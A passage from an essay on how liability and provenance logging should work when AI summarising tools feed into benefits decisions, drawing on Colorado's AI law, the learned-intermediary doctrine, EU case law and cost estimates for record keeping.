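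The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that under Colorado's new law, developers and deployers can each be liable for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault under existing law. Suppose a court awards $200,000 to an applicant whom a shortlisting tool rejected because of her sex, and assigns 60% of the fault to a vendor that knew about the bias and 40% to an employer that never looked past the first page of results. The vendor would owe $120,000 even if its contract made the employer pay for the vendor's violation, because the law voids such terms. Both companies must also keep compliance records for three years.

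This arrangement is sensible because neither party can use a contract to escape the consequences of its own carelessness. But it applies to discrimination claims, so it would rarely help someone whose letter went missing. The new law also creates no private right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its other duties.

Fault is also different from causal influence. If the summary omits the letter and the official doesn't open the file, correcting either mistake would prevent the refusal. Each mistake's causal share is therefore 100%, for a total of 200%, and no experiment can establish how a court should divide liability between them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Experiments can help assess contribution, but provenance records are more useful for the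 other three, which depend on what people knew and could have done.

### The comparison with prescription drugs

US drug law has long dealt with products that reach people through an expert. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. The duty to inform the patient then passes to the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the drug's risks against the patient's needs.

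The doctrine doesn't protect a maker that warned the doctor badly or sold a contaminated batch. Some courts have found that aggressive promotion cancelled out a warning. Others have refused to apply the doctrine to mass vaccination, where no doctor assesses each patient.

The doctrine doesn't govern benefits software, but its limits suggest when a warning to an official should protect a vendor. An official who has the full file and an hour to read it resembles the prescribing doctor, while one who has six minutes per claim is closer to the staff of a vaccination clinic. In the second case, advice to "always check the source documents" should give little protection to a vendor that knows how its customers work, and even less to one that promises in its brochure that nobody will need the file again.

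A good warning would also be specific. A doctor can use the information that a drug causes liver damage in one patient in a thousand. Similarly, an official who reads "in tests on 200 files, the first page left out the decisive fact in six" can judge how often to expect a problem, which she can't do from "summaries may contain errors". But while a patient can usually refuse a drug after hearing about its risks, the applicant can't refuse to have her file summarised if nobody tells her about it.

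### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The log in the benefits office would contain medical details about applicants and a minute-by-minute record of how officials work. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance records can themselves be sensitive and create new legal obligations. The office could reduce the risk by storing references to documents instead of copies, and by deleting the record of officials' clicks once the time for appeals has passed. It couldn't delete everything quickly, because the AI Act requires deployers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and an appeal may well take longer.

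Vendors will object that records expose trade secrets. This objection is weak when a log only names a tool and its version, but stronger when it includes the vendor's instructions to the model. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person who was scored may see. The same approach could work for vendors' instructions. Withholding trials avoid the problem because the office can measure how a tool affects its decisions without knowing how the tool works.

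At 100 kilobytes a claim, the office's log would take up about 5 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Staff time costs more. If reading a full file takes 20 minutes longer than reading a summary, withholding 5,000 summaries would add about 1,670 hours of work, or roughly one official's working year. That is reasonable for an office with 50,000 claims but not for one with 500, so small offices would have to rely on trials that vendors or ministries run across many offices.

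Record keepers also have a reason to slant the records, because the records may show who was at fault. Automatic capture and digital signatures make later tampering harder, but they can't recover what the office chose not to record.

### Where to stop tracing

If every contribution needed a record and a trial, the office would have to study its scanner, its search engine and its electricity supply. The chain may also have no beginning, since Cen and colleagues point out that "upstream" is relative and that some relationships form loops, as when data from a product's users goes back to the company that supplied its model. Cobbe and colleagues accept that some suppliers provide only supporting services that don't meaningfully affect outcomes, and they give less priority to parts that someone could swap without changing the result. That is a good reason to leave out the electricity supply, but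 not necessarily the scanner, since a worse one might lose a page.

Four possible cut-off rules give different answers for three tools.

| Keep tracing if... | Scanner | Summarising tool | Tool that picks molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| it handles many cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| its errors usually get through | No, if garbled text makes officials open the original | Yes, if officials read little else | Yes, for useful molecules it rejects |
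| the harm is hard to reverse | Same answer as for the summarising tool | Depends on what months without income do to the applicant | Yes, for patients who needed the missing drug |
| no later check would catch the error | No, if the original image stays in the file | Yes, if officials rarely open the file | No for harmful drugs, yes for useful ones it rejects |

Scale is easy to count, but alone it would cover most ordinary office software and miss a rarely used tool that does severe damage. Transmission is the most informative criterion, but the hardest to know before anyone has used the tool. Reversibility is easier to judge in advance, but it describes the final harm, so it is often the same for every tool in a pipeline and can't distinguish the scanner from the summary. The presence of a later check can distinguish them, but it is also the easiest criterion to fake. A check should therefore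 count only if the reviewer can see the original evidence and, according to the log, usually looks at it.

The criteria work better together. If the scanner garbles a decisive page in 0.1% of 50,000 files a year, 50 files are affected. If officials are misled by a tenth of those, and later checks miss three-quarters of the resulting errors, the scanner causes about four wrong refusals a year. The summarising tool causes 150. A regulator could reasonably set the threshold for tracing somewhere between those two figures.

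Before launch, when nobody has figures for scale and transmission, an office could require a log and a test on closed files only for tools whose errors would cause harm that is hard to reverse and that an independent check would miss. After a year, the office could use the results to estimate scale and transmission, and lift the requirement for tools that turn out to matter little. The scanner would never need a risk assessment, provided the original images stayed in the file and officials opened them when the text looked wrong.

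Scale has to be measured across all customers, though, because no single office would see more than a handful of wrong refusals caused by the scanner. The vendor would have to collect error reports from every office and add them up.
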